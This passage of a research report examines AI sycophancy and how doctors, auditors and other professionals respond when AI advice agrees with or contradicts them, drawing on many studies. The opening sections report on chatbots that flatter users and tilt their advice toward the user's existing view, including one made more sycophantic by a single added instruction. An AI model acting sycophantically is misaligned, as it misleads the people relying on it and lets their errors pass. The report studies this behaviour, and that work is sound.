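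The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by less than the standard one, although the difference was not always statistically significant. It also made participants more certain of their answers, but they did not reward it for this. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared how well three parts of sycophancy predicted participants' decisions. The balance of supporting and opposing considerations predicted them best, and flattery predicted them least well.

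Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation they like best. They sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the standard chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic version with the added instruction. Sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024. If the slight rise in the data continued, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic version.

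Companies can evidently build more sycophantic models, since the researchers did so with a single sentence, but they were not selling them in early 2026. Users may not have wanted more sycophancy, or companies may have feared another embarrassment like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The models on sale are therefore, on their own, weak evidence of what users prefer.

### Why the experiments differ

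The experiments compared different amounts of agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took the user's side with one that often did not, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable AI with an even more agreeable one. People might like an AI more as it becomes more agreeable, up to a point, beyond which more agreement makes no difference or slightly puts them off. Hall and Hart's results fit this pattern, because their participants liked the ordinary model about as much as the validating one and more than the one that challenged them.

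Even if users' bliss point, the level of agreement they like best, is near that of current models, a firm might prevent more errors with less agreement. The bliss point could also be lower than the level users now get. Conlon and Schwardmann did not offer participants a chatbot less sycophantic than the standard one, so they could not test whether people would have preferred it. Their results are evidence against a demand for more sycophancy, but they do not show how people would respond to a candid AI.

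The subject of the conversation may matter too. An AI that tells someone they wronged a friend is criticising their character, but few people take much pride in their estimate of a stranger's tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy might have stronger effects on decisions that involve a person's identity or ego. Their participants wanted AI help more often on complex tasks and on tasks with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones.

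Professional work can involve both questions of fact and personal pride. Whether a patient has a damaged heart is a question of fact, but a physician who has just told a colleague that the patient has reflux also has some pride at stake. An analyst may feel the same about a valuation that already has their name on it.

The studies also differed in what participants could lose by being wrong. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments lost nothing if they misjudged a dispute, while many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could miss a bonus of a few dollars. Neither team varied the stakes to test their effect, but if such a small sum makes people less interested in flattery, professionals who bear even a modest share of the loss from an error might want candour.

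### Trust and agreement among professionals

Two studies found that professionals trusted an AI more when it agreed with them. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases to assess, along with recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept a recommendation that matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them.

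Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 12 radiographers from across the United Kingdom with extra training in writing diagnoses from X-rays. Each read 18 examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder. After giving their own opinion, they saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced an AI, then its verdict of normal or abnormal. The AI was an image classifier built for the study, not a chatbot. The radiographers rated their trust in it from 0 to 5 after both the heatmap and the verdict.

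The more they agreed with the AI, the more they trusted it. The correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6 for the heatmaps and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the verdicts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On the abnormal examinations, they disagreed 45.8% of the time with the areas the heatmaps marked.

However, an AI that agrees with competent radiographers is often right, and this study could not separate agreement from accuracy. The researchers had no confirmed diagnoses for the images, so they treated the radiographers' most common answer as correct. But the radiographers often disagreed with each other. On the six examinations that all 12 read, their agreement scored only 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When the AI disagreed with a radiographer, nobody could be certain which was wrong.

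Neither the mock system nor the classifier was sycophantic. The professionals were judging an AI that happened to share their view, and nobody asked them to choose between a candid assistant and a sycophantic one. The two studies are therefore evidence of how professionals respond when an AI agrees with them, but not of whether they would want an AI that always agrees. Neither study included lawyers or financial analysts.

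### When it is reasonable to trust an adviser who agrees

Bashkirova and Krpan describe their participants' behaviour as confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. But someone who is usually right has good reason to trust an adviser more after it agrees with them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a psychologist who gets 90% of yes-or-no triage decisions right is trying out a new AI. The psychologist thinks the AI is equally likely to be strong, getting 95% right, or weak, getting 60% right, and assumes that its mistakes are independent of the psychologist's own.

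An AI agrees with the psychologist when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 for a strong AI and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 for a weak one. One agreement therefore raises the chance that the AI is strong from 50% to 0.86/(0.86 + 0.58), or 60%. If the AI instead disagrees, the chance falls from 50% to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.42), or 25%.

| Professional's own accuracy | Chance that the AI is strong after it agrees | Chance that the AI is strong after it disagrees |
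|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 25% |
| 60% | 53% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The less accurate a professional is, the less they can learn about an AI's quality from whether it agrees with them, and a professional who is right 50% of the time learns nothing. Experts should therefore be more suspicious than novices of an AI that contradicts them. Bashkirova and Krpan found this pattern, but among people who claimed more expertise, and people can be wrong about how good they are. After a disagreement, a psychologist who is right 60% of the time but believes the figure is 90% would put the chance that the AI is strong at 25%, when it should be 46%.

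Distrusting the AI can lead even a psychologist who really is right 90% of the time to miss errors. If the AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, this psychologist is right in 72% of the cases where the two disagree, so keeping the original judgment is the better choice in any single case. But the psychologist is wrong in the other 28%, and the firm bought the AI to catch those errors.

The argument also depends on the AI reaching its answer independently, and a sycophantic AI that has seen the psychologist's diagnosis doesn't. Suppose the psychologist now thinks the AI is equally likely to be a strong one, a weak one or one that always agrees. After one agreement, the chance that the AI is strong rises only from 33% to 35%, while the chance that it always agrees rises to 41%. After ten agreements in a row, the chance that it always agrees is 82%.

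A psychologist who had never considered the third possibility would by then be 98% sure the AI was strong. Trusting an adviser who agrees works well with an independent colleague or an image classifier that never sees the user's opinion. But with a chatbot that reads the opinion first, the same habit can lead a sensible professional to trust a sycophantic tool, even if they don't like flattery.

### Ratings, stated wishes and choices

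People may describe one kind of AI as ideal, give their highest ratings to another and keep using a third, and all three responses could be sincere. A physician might say in a survey that an assistant should question every doubtful diagnosis, then rate it poorly after a shift in which it questioned three sound ones. The same physician might use it again the next morning, remembering a blood clot it caught the month before.

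Surveys record what workers want on reflection. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees about human colleagues and AI tools they had found great, and about bad experiences with both. They drew up a list of 75 qualities from the interviews, then surveyed 1,534 employees, of whom 802 rated the qualities for an AI and 732 for a human colleague.

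The employees disagreed about whether an AI should be warm, show initiative or take responsibility for the outcomes of its work, so a vendor that makes its assistant warmer to please professionals may annoy some of them. But people imagining an ideal colleague are not in the middle of a task and do not have to put up with the qualities they ask for. Someone can value frankness in general and still resent a particular correction at the end of a long day.

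Ratings collected straight after use have the opposite weakness. They capture how the experience felt, usually before anyone knows whether the decision was right. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021, before chatbots like ChatGPT were in common use, that the designs that most reduced over-reliance on AI also received the least favourable ratings. Choudhuri and colleagues describe the same trade-off in earlier research, where people relied on the tool less but also liked it less when they had to think for themselves first. Those users may have disliked the effort more than any disagreement, since a tool can make people work harder without telling them they are wrong. Still, a firm that chose its AI by staff ratings could end up with the design that does least to prevent over-reliance.

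Choices are better evidence than ratings because people bear the consequences of what they choose. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest to measuring a choice when they asked participants which chatbot they wanted next. But participants chose within minutes of the conversation, when they knew how it had felt but not how well the advice had worked. Cheng and colleagues recorded only what people said about using the AI again, as did Hall and Hart.

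Over months of use, professionals could learn which assistant serves them better, if they find out when an assistant was wrong. An equity analyst who relied on a sycophantic assistant would see some of its earnings forecasts proved wrong within a quarter. A lawyer who relied on one to review a contract clause might never discover that it had missed a flaw, because few clauses come before a judge.

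## What professionals do when the AI contradicts them

A firm gains from a candid AI only if its professionals act on the corrections. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) provides one of the largest records of whether they do so in everyday work. It covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists at a large American hospital system read for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The hospital system introduced an AI at its eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022, and 62,915 of the scans date from after the introduction.

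The AI was an image classifier, so it could not discuss a case. When it detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed the radiologist an orange alert, with a heatmap over the suspicious area. The alert almost always appeared after the radiologist had opened the scan.

The radiologists diagnosed a clot 84% of the time when the AI flagged one, and agreed 97% of the time when it found none. Disagreements were about equally common in both directions, so these rates don't show that radiologists resist warnings more than reassurance. Out of every 1,000 scans, the radiologists rejected about 17 of the AI's flags and diagnosed a clot on about 16 scans where it had found nothing. The rates differ mainly because the AI flagged only about 107 scans and cleared the other 893, so a similar number of disagreements is a much larger share of the flags.

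The hospital system recorded the radiologists' final diagnoses but not what they thought before the alert appeared, so the 84% includes every flagged clot they would have found on their own. This means it is also not the rate at which they deferred to the AI.

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Women rejected 12% on average and men 18%, but years of experience made no clear difference. Chance probably explains part of the variation between individuals. The typical radiologist in the least busy quarter read only seven scans during the AI period, and someone who sees only two flags can reach a 50% rejection rate by rejecting one.

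### Learning or automation bias

In their first year with the AI, the radiologists rejected about 30% of its flags. That fell to 12% by the second year, then roughly levelled off. They may have learned from later tests and patients' progress that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully, which would be automation bias.

The rejection rate alone cannot distinguish radiologists who have learned when to trust the AI from those who have become careless. Suppose 10 of every 100 flags are wrong. The first group might reject all 10 of those and two correct ones. The careless group might reject three wrong flags and nine correct ones, and so diagnose seven clots that do not exist. Both groups would have rejected 12% of the flags.

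Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the AI to reduce missed diagnoses and lawsuits. That would fit the experiments in which mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had rejected a correct flag. The vendor also improved the tool's interface during the study. Patients' death rates stayed about the same after the AI was introduced, but the radiologists and the AI disagreed on only 3% of scans, so an effect of those disagreements would be hard to see in the overall death rate.

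Follow-up scans offer a little more evidence on how often radiologists were right to reject the AI's flags. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan involved the AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days. A radiologist had rejected the AI's flag on the first scan for 26 of them. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in about eight of these patients (31%) and both found none in about 17 (65%). This is too few patients to say how often the rejections were right.

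A second scan is also a poor test of the first, because clots can form or dissolve in between. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found none on 54% of the second scans. The radiologists may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clots. Even when both had found a clot the first time, they both found one again on only 36% of the second scans.

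### When clinicians commit themselves first

To measure how people respond to a contradiction, researchers need to know what those people thought beforehand. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and trainees at a South Korean hospital to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order, this time with the answers of an image classifier built for the purpose. The AI gave its diagnosis without a reason or a level of confidence. On the main question, whether the patient had one of two common middle-ear diseases or neither, it was right for 95 of the 100 images.

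The AI's answer differed from the clinician's original diagnosis in 499 cases. Clinicians adopted the AI's answer in 79.2% of these cases, and 96% of those diagnoses were correct. In the other 104 cases, 32% of their diagnoses were correct.

| Clinicians | Contradictions | Adopted the AI's answer | Right when they did not adopt it | Accuracy without the AI | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
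| 3 professors | 76 | 66% | 11 of 26 (42%) | 79% | 90% |
| 5 senior residents | 187 | 84% | 14 of 30 (47%) | 65% | 94% |
| 5 junior residents | 236 | 80% | 8 of 48 (17%) | 54% | 87% |

The professors yielded to the AI least often. They began as the most accurate group, but the senior residents overtook them once both had the AI. The professors' independence helped when the AI was wrong, which happened on five images. The three professors still reached the right diagnosis in 11 of their 15 readings of those images, while the five junior residents did so in at most 10 of their 25. But the professors also ended up wrong 27 times when the AI was right, so they would have done better overall by always adopting its answer.

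Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. In 33 cases, a clinician's original diagnosis was correct and matched the AI's, but three months later the same clinician gave a wrong one with the AI's correct answer on the screen. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary inconsistency of people reading the same image twice. The same inconsistency could make some clinicians seem to accept or reject the AI's advice when they had simply changed their minds. The comparison by seniority is also weak because it included only three professors.

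Clinicians in another study were much harder to persuade. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 doctors watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and said whether each video showed cancer or its early signs. They did this with and without Verit-AI, a system that highlights suspicious areas. The researchers checked the answers against laboratory results from tissue samples.

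Doctors made 1,034 decisions first without the AI and then with it. The AI contradicted their first answer 310 times and was right in 240 of those cases (77%), but the doctors switched to its answer in only 106 of the 310 (34%). In the 240 cases where the AI was right, they corrected 86 of their mistakes. The four experts corrected 28% of their mistakes in these cases, and the other doctors corrected 38%. The experts were also more confident than the others, whether or not the AI was right.

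When asked why they had disregarded the AI, the doctors often could not give a specific reason and said that its suggestion "did not feel right". But in a survey they rated its predictions as fairly trustworthy, and most would recommend it, especially for inexperienced colleagues.

It is unclear why the ear specialists followed the AI so much more often. The two groups were about equally accurate on their own, but Verit-AI was right in 85% of decisions and the ear classifier in 95%, so the doctors examining the gullet had reason to be somewhat more sceptical. The ear classifier also gave a plain diagnosis, while Verit-AI's highlighting sometimes flickered on and off. The three-month gap may have mattered too, because someone who has forgotten an earlier answer has less reason to defend it.

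### Giving the AI too little weight

A professional can partly change their mind when an AI contradicts them. A radiologist who thought pneumonia unlikely might decide, after seeing the AI's result, that it is fairly likely. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured such shifts by asking 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. In some cases the radiologists also saw the probabilities from CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019, and in some they saw the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert did not have. The standard for accuracy was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

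CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when CheXpert was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when CheXpert was uncertain. They also reduced accuracy when the radiologist had been confident, without the AI, that the disease was absent.

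Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the disease is present than when it is absent. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has weights b and d both equal to 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and the AI's evidence is 16. The odds should rise to 16 to 4, or 80%. If b is only 0.5, the AI's evidence counts as 4, the square root of 16, and the radiologist's odds rise only to 4 to 4, or 50%.

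The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own judgment, which they call automation neglect. This makes the AI less useful but cannot make decisions worse, because the radiologist still adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough. The harm comes from the radiologists also treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Both look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already counted part of the AI's evidence.

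If the AI's evidence should count as only 2 after allowing for this overlap, the correct odds are 2 to 4, or 33%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap and applies half weight to the original 16 ends up at 50%, which is too high. So a radiologist who generally gives the AI too little weight can still give it too much in a case like this. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are better left to either the radiologist or the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes.

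People outside the professions do not seem especially stubborn when an AI contradicts them. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 Americans to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI's opinion and let them change their answers. They revised their estimates most when the AI contradicted a view they held with near certainty. But they had no expertise to defend. The experts on Barrett's oesophagus, who were more confident than their colleagues, corrected fewer of their mistakes.

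### Auditors and hiring managers

Auditors can react differently to the same evidence when it comes from an AI. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors an imaginary case about a bank that might have set aside too little money for bad loans. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the 170 participants were senior associates at the four largest accounting firms. Their firm's analysis suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million, but the bank's managers did not want to change the figure. Some participants read that the analysis came from the firm's human specialists, and others read that the same analysis came from its AI.

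When the bank used a systematic method based on market data, auditors who heard from the AI proposed an average correction of $11.2 million, while those who heard from human specialists proposed $19.8 million. When the bank relied on its loan officers' judgment, the averages were $19.9 million and $22.1 million, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The auditors discounted the AI mainly when the client's figures looked rigorous. But the bank could tilt the result under either method, and in this case it had left out the least favourable of three property price indices.

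Because the evidence was the same, this finding is about people and does not depend on how good the AI was. But only 4% of the auditors had used AI on an audit, and the contrast between the bank's two methods loses statistical significance if the analysis includes 29 people who misremembered details of the case. The AI also contradicted the client, not a judgment the auditor had already made, so an auditor who backs down may be avoiding an argument with the client more than defending a personal opinion. Auditors' reactions may also depend on how their firm presents the tool. In a later study by two of the same researchers, reliance varied with how the firm described the AI's ability to adapt, according to Gies College of Business (2025).

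The harm to a firm is easier to see in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red by comparing their answers with those of earlier workers whose performance was known. Managers could still hire whomever they liked.

In the working-paper version, Hoffman and colleagues estimate that workers stayed about 25% longer after a company introduced the test. Longer stays mattered to the companies because half of the workers whose departures appear in the data left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. But managers often made exceptions to the test's ranking, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was still available. They made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

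Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even compared with other managers at the same location. The researchers found no evidence that these workers were more productive while they stayed, which might have justified the exceptions, but they could check this for only about a quarter of the workers. The managers probably did not supervise their hires' daily work, so the companies bore most of the cost of the early departures.

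This evidence is observational. The researchers could see who was hired but not who had turned down an offer, so a manager whose green applicants all declined would wrongly appear to have ignored the test. The recruiters also weren't experts in the sense that a radiologist is. But the study covers hundreds of managers making real decisions and measures something the firm cares about, which the medical experiments do not.

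### Lawyers and lenders

Some professionals avoid contradictions by not opening the tool. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave American public defenders (lawyers for people who cannot afford one) software that predicted their clients' sentences. The lawyers had expressed strong interest in advance, and the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did in tests. But the lawyers used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

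In interviews, the lawyers said a new tool had to offer a lot before they would change how they worked. Some also distrusted software that lacked information they had about a case, even though its predictions were better than theirs. The low use is a warning for firms that rely on surveys of what their staff want. But a busy lawyer may ignore any new program, even one that always agrees, so the low use does not show that lawyers dislike correction.

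There is less evidence from lending. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) cites work by Carter and Hersh at a large bank where, after seeing an algorithm's predictions, most managers kept their beliefs about how loans would perform. Whether those managers should have changed their minds depends on what they knew about the borrowers and how the loans turned out.

### The case for overriding

A professional often has information the AI lacks. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray might be pus from an infection or blood from a tumour. A persistent cough makes infection more likely, but an AI that sees only the image cannot take the cough into account. Radiologists' estimates came 4% closer to the experts' opinion when Agarwal and colleagues gave them the clinical history. The researchers also calculated that perfectly combining a radiologist's judgment with the prediction of the AI, CheXpert, would be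 more accurate than using either alone.

Lenders may have similar knowledge. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a model whose prediction about an applicant is uncertain because its training data include few similar people. A loan officer who knows more about the applicant's circumstances could reasonably approve a loan that the model would refuse. But the officer could also refuse someone the model would approve, and if such refusals fall mostly on one group, lending becomes less fair than if the model had decided alone. These cases are hypothetical, but they show that the freedom to overrule a model allows a loan officer to correct its bias or to act on their own bias.

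Overriding the AI also protects against its mistakes. The doctors in the Barrett's study overlooked many good corrections, but they kept 50 of the 70 correct diagnoses that Verit-AI contradicted.

This defence holds only if what the professional knows and the AI doesn't outweighs everything the AI got right. The public defenders had extra information, and their predictions were still worse. A professional may also count the same fact twice, or give too much weight to a vivid detail from an interview.

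The defence may also weaken as AI tools gain access to more information. Most of the medical evidence here concerns classifiers that were given a single kind of image, while the hospital's assistant in the troponin example processes the blood tests and the notes. It still has no information about a patient looking grey and sweating unless somebody writes it down. A physician who overrides it because of the patient's appearance has a better case than one who has read only the same chart.

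### Separating justified overrides from defensive ones

An override is justified if the evidence available at the time favoured the professional's judgment, and defensive if the professional was mainly protecting an earlier opinion or their standing. A firm cannot tell these apart by counting overrides. In the model that Hoffman and colleagues use, managers overrule a hiring test more often when they have better private information, but also when they are more biased. Better information leads to better hires and bias leads to worse ones, so the researchers compared the managers' results. Results were worse for the managers who overruled the test most often, which suggests that bias or error played a part, although some individual exceptions may have been wise.

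How much harm each mistake does also matters. If a missed disease again does nine times as much harm as a needless test, testing is worthwhile above a 10% chance of disease. A physician who rejects the warning about troponin then needs to be more than 90% sure of being right. If the AI instead reports no danger and the physician is worried, a 10% chance of being right is enough to justify more tests. A hospital that judged both kinds of override by how often they were correct would discourage physicians from being careful.

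To estimate how often professionals are right when the AI disagrees, a firm needs to know what the professional thought before seeing the AI's answer, what information each had, and what turned out to be true. The lung-clot records don't include the professional's earlier opinion and contain little about what turned out to be true. The Barrett's study had both, because the doctors answered without the AI and a laboratory had examined the tissue. Where no such test exists, the firm could ask experts who have seen neither the professional's answer nor the AI's to review a random sample of cases, including some where the two agreed.

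Outcomes alone can mislead, because a decision often determines which outcomes anyone sees. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, so it can check overrides that approved loans but not overrides that rejected them. Likewise, a hospital is more likely to discover a missed clot if someone was worried enough to order another scan.

Data on how professionals use the tool can also help. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often radiologists moved their cursor over the image behind an alert. Radiologists who did so for 8% of alerts accepted about 81% of the AI's flags, as did those who did so for 45%. Those in between, at 26%, accepted 91%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group mostly ignored the alerts, while the 45% group examined them closely and found reasons to disagree. A hospital would have more reason to worry about the 8% group, even though both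 groups overrode the AI about equally often.

Even complete records of this kind would not show a professional's motive, since an honest mistake and a defensive one can look identical. An experiment could get closer by keeping the evidence the same and varying only how much the professional has to defend. For instance, some physicians might see the AI's warning before telling a colleague their diagnosis, and others just after. If the second group rejected more of the correct warnings, private information could not explain the difference, because both groups would know the same things about the patient.

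## When the AI is wrong and the professional follows it

Suppose the hospital's assistant summarises the chart of a patient with chest pain. It reports the troponin level as normal, based on the previous day's blood test. A newer test shows a raised level, but the physician would have to open the laboratory results to see it.

The mistake can reach the patient because the physician reads the summary before settling on an opinion and uses it as a starting point, which psychologists call anchoring. The physician then notices what fits a harmless explanation, such as pain after meals, and gives less thought to what doesn't. Checking the laboratory results takes effort, and skipping the check usually does no harm because the assistant's summaries are usually right. The physician signs the note, adopting the assistant's error, and sends the patient home.

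Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 experiment in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

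Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without checking easily available evidence that contradicts it, like the physician who never opens the laboratory results. In the strong form, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. A physician might see the raised troponin and assume that the assistant had a good reason to discount it. Making the laboratory results easier to open would help only with the weak form.

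They also argue that some errors don't count as automation bias, because an unreasonable workload left the person no time to check. This matters for deciding who is at fault, since a breast radiologist who has less than three minutes for each patient's scans may accept a wrong AI result for reasons the hospital controls.

### A trial with planted errors

Some researchers plant mistakes in the advice they give people, so that they know which advice is wrong and can measure how often people follow it. Qazi and colleagues did this in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

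Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Without knowing which group an answer came from, three physicians scored it on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

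| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Nobody had to read GPT-4o's recommendations, but about 70% of the physicians in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

The averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the planted errors on the three cases that contained them. If the second group was as accurate as the first on its three error-free cases, its 76.1% average means it found the correct leading diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. By this estimate, the physicians still got most of those cases right, but in nearly three out of ten, the errors led them to miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have made.

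Some of that loss may reflect a lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The first group had good advice on all six cases and the second on only three. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice than with bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, though it did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice. Because the researchers planted the errors, the trial measured how physicians handle wrong answers, regardless of how often GPT-4o gives them. In a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who also saw ratings of the advice's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

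Clinicians also follow wrong outputs in everyday practice, and did so before chatbots existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received drugs they did not need in a tenth of cases.

### Doubting the advice and following it anyway

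People who say they distrust an AI may follow it as readily as anyone else. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each physician received accurate advice on six and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the physicians were told it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

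The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses. Both groups of physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it had. On the two X-rays with wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis both times. Some of them might have been wrong even without advice, which the experiment did not test. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected the wrong advice both times.

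Participants saw the advice along with the X-ray, before forming their own opinion. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice anchored participants and led them to look for features that supported it. They point out that physicians normally look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice.

Participants' trust also did not match their behaviour in an experiment with more recent AI advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel. Each read 21 short fictional cases, with a diagnosis and recommendation that GPT-4 had helped to draft. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated how much they trusted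 it. They then learned whether it was correct, and gained or lost ten points accordingly.

Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680). These figures count 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those answers, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones. Their trust was about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale when the recommendation was wrong.

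Participants could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent. They made the right choice 66% of the time, while rejecting everything would have been right 52% of the time. But they often failed to reject a recommendation even when they noticed it looked weaker, although they had been told about the AI's earlier mistakes and were losing points for accepting more.

This could be the strong form of automation bias, in which people have doubts and defer anyway. However, the averages do not show that the same person doubted a particular recommendation and then accepted it. The researchers also did not verify that participants were nurses or physicians, and diagnosing a patient from a short description is not a nurse's usual work. Participants could only accept or reject, while a real nurse with doubts could ask a colleague. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often nurses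 would follow bad advice on a ward. It is better evidence that a firm cannot use its staff's stated trust in an AI to predict whether they will catch its mistakes.

### Experience and explanations

Experience offers some protection against following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

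| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the advice didn't mislead them. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

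Unlike the simulated system in that experiment, a chatbot can give reasons. Reasons should help a professional spot a mistake, but a fluent explanation can also make a mistake more convincing. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this with two groups in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

The first group, 623 members of the public, judged whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person saw 12 photographs, and an image classifier labelled ten of them correctly. Some people saw only the classifier's answer and confidence level. Others also saw a heatmap, similar photographs or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

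Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. When the classifier was right, they raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the answer alone. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. GPT-4V's task was to explain the classifier's answer, so it produced reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. When the classifier called one harmless mole melanoma, GPT-4V gave the mole's mismatched halves as a reason. Asymmetry can be a sign of melanoma, but unusual harmless moles can be uneven too.

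Even so, the written explanations helped on average because the classifier was usually right. Over ten right answers and two wrong ones, the average gain is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1)/12, or about 7.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the answer alone. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the written explanation would lose its advantage once the classifier was right less than about 58% of the time. An explanation that persuades people whether or not the answer is right is therefore useful only when the AI is already fairly accurate, and it makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

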